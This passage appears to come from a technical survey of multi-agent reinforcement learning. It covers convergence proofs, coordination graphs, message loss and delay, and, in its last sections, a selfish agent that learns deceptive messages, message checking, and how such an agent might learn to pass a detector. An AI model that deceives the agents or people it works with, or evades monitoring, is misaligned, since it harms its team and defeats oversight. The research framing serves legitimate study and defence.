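where $\bar r$ is the largest reward and $A$ the largest number of actions. It also requires a discount factor below 0.8 and weak influence between neighbours. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the minimum is about 4,500, whereas VPP used 0.2. At such a weight the goal is almost entirely to act at random. The paper's constants imply that in a team of 25 agents with five actions each, no action can be more than about 0.003% likelier than another. Two agents at two doors would each go left between 49.94% and 50.06% of the time.

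The guarantee is therefore much weaker than "near the global optimum" suggests, and its bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an entropy weight of twice the minimum, influences small enough to give $\mu = 1$, and the paper's own method for estimating returns, the second term is $120/(\kappa/2+1)$. A team that always acts at random has the highest possible entropy, and no team can earn more than 2 in reward, so the random team is never more than 2 below the optimum. The theorem gives a tighter bound than this only if $\kappa$ exceeds 118 hops.

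The experiments are more encouraging. Five to 15 agents stand in a line while an infection spreads along it, and each can give up 0.3 in reward for a 40% chance of protecting itself. A good policy must account for how close the infection is. In the tests with eight agents, the entropy weights were between 0.02 and 0.1 and the discount factor was 0.95, both far outside the range the theorem covers. Agents that used more hops reached a higher return but learned more slowly. The agents changed their probabilities only slightly in each update. This works much like damping and may be why the low entropy weights caused no trouble. The paper calls the limit on the discount factor an artefact of the proof, but considers a minimum entropy weight hard to avoid.

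Guarantees are easier to get when agents decide in order. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* proves that its version of policy iteration converges in finitely many steps. The theorem for Bayesian-network policies assumes convergence and describes only the endpoint.

### Deep networks and learned messages

Two papers replace the linear critic with a deep one. Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that the gap to the global optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ training iterations. In their method, neighbours repeatedly average their temporal-difference errors, so each agent learns how the team's reward compared with the prediction. *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (2025) also proves global convergence, for a method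 in which neighbours exchange network parameters.

Any guarantee that agents choosing independently will reach the global optimum needs conditions strong enough to exclude some games or starting points. In the earlier game, meeting at the left-hand door pays 2 and meeting at the right-hand door pays 1. If each agent starts by going left 10% of the time, going left earns an agent 0.2 on average and going right earns 0.9. A method that follows the team's gradient in small steps therefore leads both agents to the right-hand door and can't find the better one from that starting point.

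In the 2025 actor-critic method, each agent's policy still takes the whole network's state as its input, so the agents communicate to train and not to act. Agents also communicate to train and not to act in *Provably Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Fully Decentralized Communication* (Lidard, Madhushani and Leonard, 2021), where they pass on their experience over several hops. If the experience reaches everyone, the bound on the return that 25 agents lose while learning is five times the bound for a single agent, instead of 25 times. This bound holds only if the agents work on separate copies of the same task and never affect each other. When they do interact, the network can determine whether learning converges. For Q-learning in games on random networks, convergence depends on how much the agents explore, the payoffs and the expected number of neighbours, according to *Convergence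 and Connectivity* (2025).

*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) addresses the question more directly, because its agents learn what to share as well as how to act. At each time step, an agent decides which parts of its history to reveal to all the others, with a penalty for sharing. Finding a nearly optimal team strategy is intractable in general. It is easier when the problem is quasi-classical, meaning that whenever one agent's action affects what a second agent observes, the second also knows what the first knew when it acted. Under some further conditions, the time and number of samples needed are quasi-polynomial, so they grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

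NeurComm's timing happens to fit the quasi-classical condition. A light's action changes the neighbouring queue one step later, and the neighbour receives the light's memory from the time of the action in that same step. If the memories preserved everything, each light would have the information its neighbour had when it acted. But the memories have only 64 units, and the theorem is about agents that share parts of their actual history, which have a fixed meaning. Agents that learn to send vectors must also develop a way to encode information in them.

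*Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) does cover learned vectors. It proves convergence for a policy that is a message-passing neural network, if training projects the weights back into a bounded set whenever they leave it. But a single policy controls the whole dynamic network, so the messages are inner layers of one learner, as in the argument about $J(\theta)$ above.

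None of these proofs covers separate agents that observe only part of the environment, act on messages learned by deep networks, and train at the same time. NeurComm's agents violate several of the proofs' assumptions.

| | Consensus actor-critic | Localised policy iteration | NeurComm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents act on | The whole state | States within $\kappa$ hops | Nearby states and learned messages |
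| Value estimate | Linear, with fixed features | Table for a neighbourhood | Neural network that uses the agent's memory |
| Neighbours exchange | Critic weights | States, action probabilities and value tables | States, action probabilities and memories |
| Training provably approaches | A local optimum, if the critic's error is small | The optimum of a goal dominated by randomness | Nothing known |

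The critic's changing features may be the hardest problem to fix. In consensus actor-critic, slowing the policy updates is enough for convergence because the critic's features never change. In NeurComm, the policy and the critic share the same memory, so each policy update also changes the critic's inputs. A designer could freeze the senders while the critics adjust, but even a convergence proof for that scheme might guarantee only a local optimum.

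### Equilibria that a team should leave

For a team, a local optimum can be a very poor outcome. Take the two hunters again, who earn 10 if both try to catch the dangerous animal, and let the team lose $c$ if only one tries. If the partner tries with probability $q$, trying earns $10q - c(1-q)$ on average and holding back earns $-cq$. Trying is therefore better only if

$$q > \frac{c}{10 + 2c}.$$

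With a penalty of 2, trying is worthwhile for a hunter only if its partner tries more than one time in seven. (If only the lone hunter were penalized, the threshold would be one in six.) Below the threshold, each hunter learns to try less often, which gives the other less reason to try, until both give up. Above it, each gives the other more reason to try, and they end up with a reward of 10.

The hunters' game has three Nash equilibria: both hunters try and the team earns 10, both hold back and it earns 0, or each tries with probability 1/7 and it earns about −0.29 on average. Training won't stay at the third, because any deviation from it grows. But both holding back is a local optimum, so training could still end there under a convergence guarantee like that of consensus actor-critic.

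A partner that picks among six actions at random tries to catch the animal one time in six, just often enough to make a hunter's own attempt worthwhile. But if the partner is next to the animal only half the time, it helps in one case out of twelve, and the hunters learn to hold back, which is another example of relative overgeneralisation.

Learned messages could help if they convey intentions. A hunter that receives a policy fingerprint showing that another hunter is 90% likely to try can learn a high value for trying in that case. But a hunter has to be inclined to try before it can send such a message, and early in training each hunter has reason to become less inclined.

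### Eight hunters and eight prey

Böhmer and colleagues tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with eight agents and eight prey. Catching a prey takes two neighbouring agents and earns the team a reward of 10. Both agents and the prey then leave the grid, so the team can earn at most 40. If an agent tries alone, the team receives a penalty.

They compared DCG with VDN, the same method without edges. VDN adds up a separate value for each agent, so it can't represent that trying is good only if a neighbour also tries. Both did equally well without a penalty. As the penalty rose, VDN became less reliable, and at 1.5 it failed completely. By the formula above, a penalty of 1.5 requires help in only 12% of attempts, but on this grid, help requires a second agent to be beside the same prey and try in the same step.

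With a penalty of 2, the results depended on which actions a method could value together.

| Method | What it can give a value to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, IQL | Each agent's action | Return of 0 |
| DCG with a line, star or ring | Action pairs on 7 or 8 edges | Near-optimal in some runs, 0 in others |
| DCG with every pair connected | Action pairs on all 28 edges | Near-optimal in all runs |
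| QTRAN | All eight actions together | Learned the task, but more slowly |

QMIX combines the agents' values using a learned function whose output never decreases when one agent's value rises. IQL trains each agent separately. QTRAN was slower because it had to learn about so many joint actions.

The graph affected which policy the agents learned as well as how well they could maximise the payoffs. Max-plus finds the best joint action on trees, such as a line or a star, but can miss it on the fully connected graph. If maximisation had been the main difficulty, the line and the star should have outperformed the fully connected graph.

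Böhmer and colleagues suggest that the failed runs had bad luck early on. A line graph connects only seven of the 28 pairs of agents. If the first successful catches are all by unconnected pairs, the graph has no payoffs for those pairs that could represent the value of trying together. The penalties keep each agent's individual value for trying low, so the agents stop trying, and the connected pairs never learn what a joint catch is worth. A graph that seems adequate for the final policy can therefore be too sparse for learning it.

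A second task tested the value of shared information without relative overgeneralisation. An agent could catch prey alone, but a coin toss at every step decided whether this earned a reward of 1 or −1. Only agents near one corner of the grid could see the result. VDN, QMIX, IQL and QTRAN could at best learn to drive prey into that corner. With DCG, one agent could watch the corner while the agents connected to it hunted elsewhere, because each payoff depends on both agents' observations. Every graph that Böhmer and colleagues tried beat the four methods without one, and the fully connected graph was again the best.

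Agents with learned messages can also escape relative overgeneralisation. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses attention to decide how strongly agents are connected and a GNN to pass information between them. This method did best on a similar task with eight predators and eight prey. A central network that received everyone's observations in one long list didn't learn to catch prey properly when there was a penalty, so having all the information was not enough. The result is encouraging for learned communication, but it comes from experiments on one kind of task and doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

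Another remedy is to make agents optimistic. In *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) have each agent sample several possible next states and learn from the one with the highest value. A hunter then values an attack by what happens when its partner joins in, instead of by the average outcome. The risk is that an optimistic agent can't distinguish luck from cooperation. If an attack succeeds one time in ten by chance, the best sample looks just as good as one that a partner made possible.

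DCG and VDN performed about equally well on almost all of the six StarCraft maps tested, and Böhmer and colleagues conclude that this popular benchmark most likely doesn't involve relative overgeneralisation. A method can therefore do well on it and still fail when agents have to take a risk together.

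## Does the joint policy hold up when messages are late, lost or self-interested?

Most of the results so far assume that agents exchange messages simultaneously, that every message arrives, and that all agents work for the same reward. Real networks often violate the first two assumptions, and an agent with its own goal violates the third.

### Updating whenever a message arrives

In synchronised max-plus, an agent waits for a message from every neighbour before computing its own next messages, so a single lost message can leave it waiting forever. In asynchronous max-plus, an agent recomputes its messages whenever one arrives, using the latest message from each neighbour and zeros for any neighbour that hasn't sent one yet.

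Irregular timing can interrupt an oscillation, though sometimes only briefly. If the two agents who want to go through the same door each repeat the latest announcement they have received, they swap doors forever when rounds are synchronised. Suppose instead that agent 2's first announcement arrives late.

| Event | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce their first choice | Left | Right |
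| Agent 1's "left" arrives | Left | Left |
| Agent 2's first "right" arrives late | Right | Left |
| Both agents' newer announcements arrive together | Left | Right |

After the second event the agents agree, and the oscillation seems to be over. Then the late message arrives, and agent 1 switches to match a choice that agent 2 has already abandoned. If they act then, they go through different doors, although each one's choice matches the last announcement it received. If they keep exchanging messages, they soon return to where they started.

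*Effect of Asynchronous Execution and Imperfect Communication on Max-sum Belief Propagation* (Zivan, Rachmut and colleagues) gives a similar example for max-plus. Three agents are connected in a line, with each cost table split in two. If messages arrive instantly, the agents cycle through six joint actions. If the messages about agent 1's costs reach agent 2 late, agents 2 and 3 settle on the best pair of actions for themselves, and agent 1 keeps whatever action it had. In this example, the team's total cost is then at most 1 above the minimum of 6. When the late messages arrive, the cycle starts again.

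With synchronised rounds, max-plus eventually keeps following one lowest-cost route through the graph. Zivan and colleagues prove that delays can prevent this, because the messages agents produce depend on the order in which earlier ones arrive. Damping helps by making old information fade. If the damping factor is large enough, delays are bounded, and only a limited number of messages in a row can get lost, agents that reach a lowest-cost route giving each agent the same action throughout will stay on it, as they would with synchronised rounds.

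### Fifty agents with an unreliable network

Zivan and colleagues measured how message delay and loss affect solutions by simulating teams of 50 agents on random graphs, graph colouring, scale-free networks and a map where distance affects delay and loss. They generated 50 instances of each problem and compared ordinary max-plus, max-plus with a damping factor of 0.9, and a damped version that also splits each cost table roughly in half.

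Delays had little effect on the damped versions of max-plus, though lower damping factors gave less protection. Ordinary max-plus tended to find worse solutions when it ran asynchronously, but the difference was statistically significant only on scale-free networks. In graph colouring, delays improved the solutions ordinary max-plus found, probably by disrupting a rigid pattern of updates.

Ordinary max-plus generally improved as the loss rate rose from 30% to 90%, because with fewer messages it counted the same early costs fewer times. Damped max-plus usually got worse, because it needs many messages to outweigh the early ones. The version with both damping and splitting quickly reached good solutions at every loss rate, making it the most robust of the three. On dense random graphs with little loss, however, damping alone eventually found better solutions.

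For the damped versions, solution quality depended mainly on how many messages the agents had received, however late they arrived. A team with plenty of time should therefore cope with late or lost messages, but at 90% loss its agents have to send about ten times as many messages to receive the same number. The costs also stayed fixed during each run, whereas the queues at a real junction change every few seconds, so a late message may describe traffic that has already gone.

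### A shorter communication range

Agents that use learned messages usually have to act after a few rounds, so they can't wait for missing information. Shaik and colleagues, whose agents train without a central network, tested what happens when agents can reach fewer teammates by reducing the communication range from 9 units to 4 in two difficult StarCraft battles. The table gives win rates in per cent.

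| Team | Range 9 | Range 4, one round | Range 4, half as many rounds as agents | Range 4, as many rounds as agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents of one kind | 95.0 | 77.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| 10 agents of several kinds | 98.9 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 93.1 |

Even with the most rounds, the teams did about 11 and 6 percentage points worse at the shorter range, although they trained for longer. The first few extra rounds brought most of the benefit. One likely reason is that each agent could still reach about half the team directly, so a few rounds were enough to reach nearly everyone. Shaik and colleagues did not run the centrally trained methods at the shorter range, so the results don't show which approach works better there.

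Training also penalised differences between neighbours' final vectors. This helped a lot when the six agents exchanged six rounds of messages, but only slightly with one round. The penalty rewards neighbours for agreeing with each other, not for reaching messages that another round would leave unchanged.

In these tests, every message sent within range arrived. The method therefore handles limited communication, but its tolerance for lost messages remains unknown.

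### When nine messages in ten get lost

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested much harsher conditions in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*. They trained StarCraft teams with perfect links, froze their weights, and then dropped 90% of the messages at random. At this rate, a failed link stays silent for ten time steps on average.

Their remedy, Herald, is a small recurrent network that each agent runs alongside its policy. It tracks how teammates' messages change over time, fills in missing ones, and estimates how reliable each guess is. The table compares its win rates, in per cent over 1,000 battles, with those of simpler ways to handle lost messages.

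| Team | No loss | Herald | Skip missing messages | Reuse the last message | No messages at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents | 81.8 | 79.2 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 51.6 |
| 5 agents of two kinds | 80.8 | 79.3 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 50.6 |
| 3 agents | 93.0 | 91.6 | 81.4 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| 5 agents against 6 enemies | 39.3 | 30.1 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 agents in a corridor | 57.9 | 52.5 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 6.1 |

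Herald kept 92% of the original win rate on average. Reusing the last message worked fairly well for eight agents, but with five agents against six it was worse than sending nothing, which at least doesn't lead an agent to act on a teammate's old position. In the corridor, Herald also coped with loss rates it had not trained on and with bursts of lost messages.

All these teams had learned to rely on perfect links, so the simpler methods may look worse than they would in a team trained to handle lost messages. One way to train for this is to drop messages at random while the agents learn. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) lists this among earlier remedies, along with storing old messages and learning how long to wait for late ones.

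### Tests on real robots

Early work with GNNs on robots mostly assumed that these problems would not occur. *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2019) acknowledges that its robots communicate without delay. *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies* (2021) describes tests with five real robots connected by an ad hoc wireless network, and notes that earlier GNN policies had run only in centralised simulations with synchronised messages. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) reports that real-world tests were still uncommon.

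*EgoSwarm* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three robots working together to sort laundry, load and move a box, and handle a flexible wire harness. The robots learned by imitating people and other robots instead of by reinforcement learning, but they too act on learned messages from their neighbours. Each robot gives a message less weight if it is old, if the link is poor, or if the sender's position is uncertain. Training included simulated delays and lost messages.

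When Liu and colleagues dropped 30% of the messages and delayed the rest by an extra 100 milliseconds, or about three control steps, the success rate fell from 72.2% (65 of 90 trials) to 66.7% (60 of 90), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The largest drop, from 63.3% to 53.3%, was in the harness task, in which the robots constantly pull on the same object. Replacing the gradual weights with a choice between using and ignoring each message lowered the success rate further, to 45.6%, even without the added loss and delay.

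In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), teams of four robots did gradually worse as more messages were lost. In an example with 95% of messages lost, only one robot reached its goal.

### One agent with its own reward

A message can also arrive on time and be false. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can learn to send such messages simply by pursuing its own reward. They first trained teams to maximise the sum of their members' rewards, with a GNN carrying messages between nearby agents. They then replaced one member with a selfish agent and trained only that agent, using the gradient

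$$g_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[A_n \sum_j \nabla_{\theta_n} \log \pi_j(a_j \mid o)\Big].$$

The advantage $A_n$ depends only on the selfish agent's reward, and $\theta_n$ contains only its weights. But the sum includes every agent's action, because the selfish agent's messages affect what the others do. As in DIAL, the sender learns from the receivers' gradients, but here it learns which messages make them act in its favour.

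In two tasks, six agents earned rewards for being the first to visit parts of a grid. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without blocking each other. The table shows the average return per agent.

| Situation | Exploring the whole grid | Exploring one side | Reaching goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Others, with a selfish agent that sends messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
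| That selfish agent | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Others, after retraining | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| The selfish agent, after the others retrain | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

To find out what the agents were sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages. The reconstructions matched what the cooperative agents had observed. The selfish agent's messages misrepresented which cells it had already visited, which distorted the other agents' estimates of where work remained.

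The other agents could lose far more in total than the selfish agent gained. In the third task, it earned about 9 more than a member of the original team, while the other 15 agents lost about 20 each. When the selfish agent couldn't send messages, the others did almost as well as the original team, with a return of 28.0, so the harm came mainly from its messages. When Blumenkamp and Prorok gave agents separate areas, with nothing to compete for, letting the selfish agent communicate made no difference.

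Retraining restored 91% to 96% of the cooperative agents' original returns and left the selfish agent worse off than if it had never sent messages. However, Blumenkamp and Prorok did not train the cooperative and selfish agents at the same time, leaving that to future work. A selfish agent that kept learning might find new ways to mislead the team.

### False messages can settle too

Blumenkamp and Prorok prove that, under standard conditions, training converges to a local maximum for the cooperative team and, for the selfish agent, to a local maximum of its own return. We therefore can't tell from a convergence proof whose interests the messages serve.

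The same is true of messages within a single decision. Take the three traffic lights in a row that used max-plus to agree on green for northbound traffic, earning 6. Suppose light 3 now falsely reports an eastbound queue worth 3 to clear. Its message to light 2 changes from (1, 3) to (4, 3), with the eastbound value first. The messages still settle after two rounds, but every light now has a sum of 8 for eastbound and 6 for northbound. All three turn green for eastbound traffic, and the team actually earns only 5.

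Because there are no cycles or ties, max-plus is guaranteed to find the best joint action for the payoffs it received, and it has, but those payoffs reflect a queue that doesn't exist. Light 2 can't detect this from the messages, even after another round, because a light with a real queue would send exactly the same numbers. To expose the false report, the team needs other evidence, such as a detector that light 3 doesn't control.

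### Checking the messages

Agents can detect tampering by comparing copies of a message that arrived by different routes. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) applies this to consensus actor-critic, in which neighbours average their critics, by having agents also relay their neighbours' messages. If the network has enough spare routes and an attacker can corrupt only a limited number of transmissions per step, training provably converges to the same result as it would without an attack. Earlier methods guaranteed only a result near it.

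The proof requires linear critics and honest agents. A dishonest sender can send every agent the same false message, and all the copies will match. Lee and Panagou cite a proof that learning optimal policies is generally impossible when agents themselves may behave arbitrarily.

To find suspicious behaviour, *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) ranks traffic lights by how unusual their actions and learned communication links are, using networks trained with BayesG. The ranking's score is the chance that a faulty light looks more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. No single kind of evidence worked best for every fault. On a grid of 25 lights with 10% of them faulty, the combined evidence scored 0.843 when the faulty lights received inverted queue readings, and behaviour alone scored 0.917 when they coordinated their signals. On a grid of 100 lights, the combined method scored up to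 0.982, for coordinated faults and for lights stuck on one setting.

Herald instead compares each incoming message with the message expected from that sender. Hu and colleagues tested it against randomly altered messages, old messages presented as new, and changes calculated to push the receiver towards a different action. The calculated changes did the most harm, and screening messages this way restored much of the lost performance. But when only 10 of a message's 33 entries were wrong, accepting it sometimes worked better than rejecting it, since even a partly false message could be useful when 90% of genuine ones were missing.

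Hu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each kind of manipulation, and Murimi's faulty lights followed preset rules. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent instead learned from reward which messages worked. If a detector screened its messages, the same training could also teach it to send false ones that look normal.
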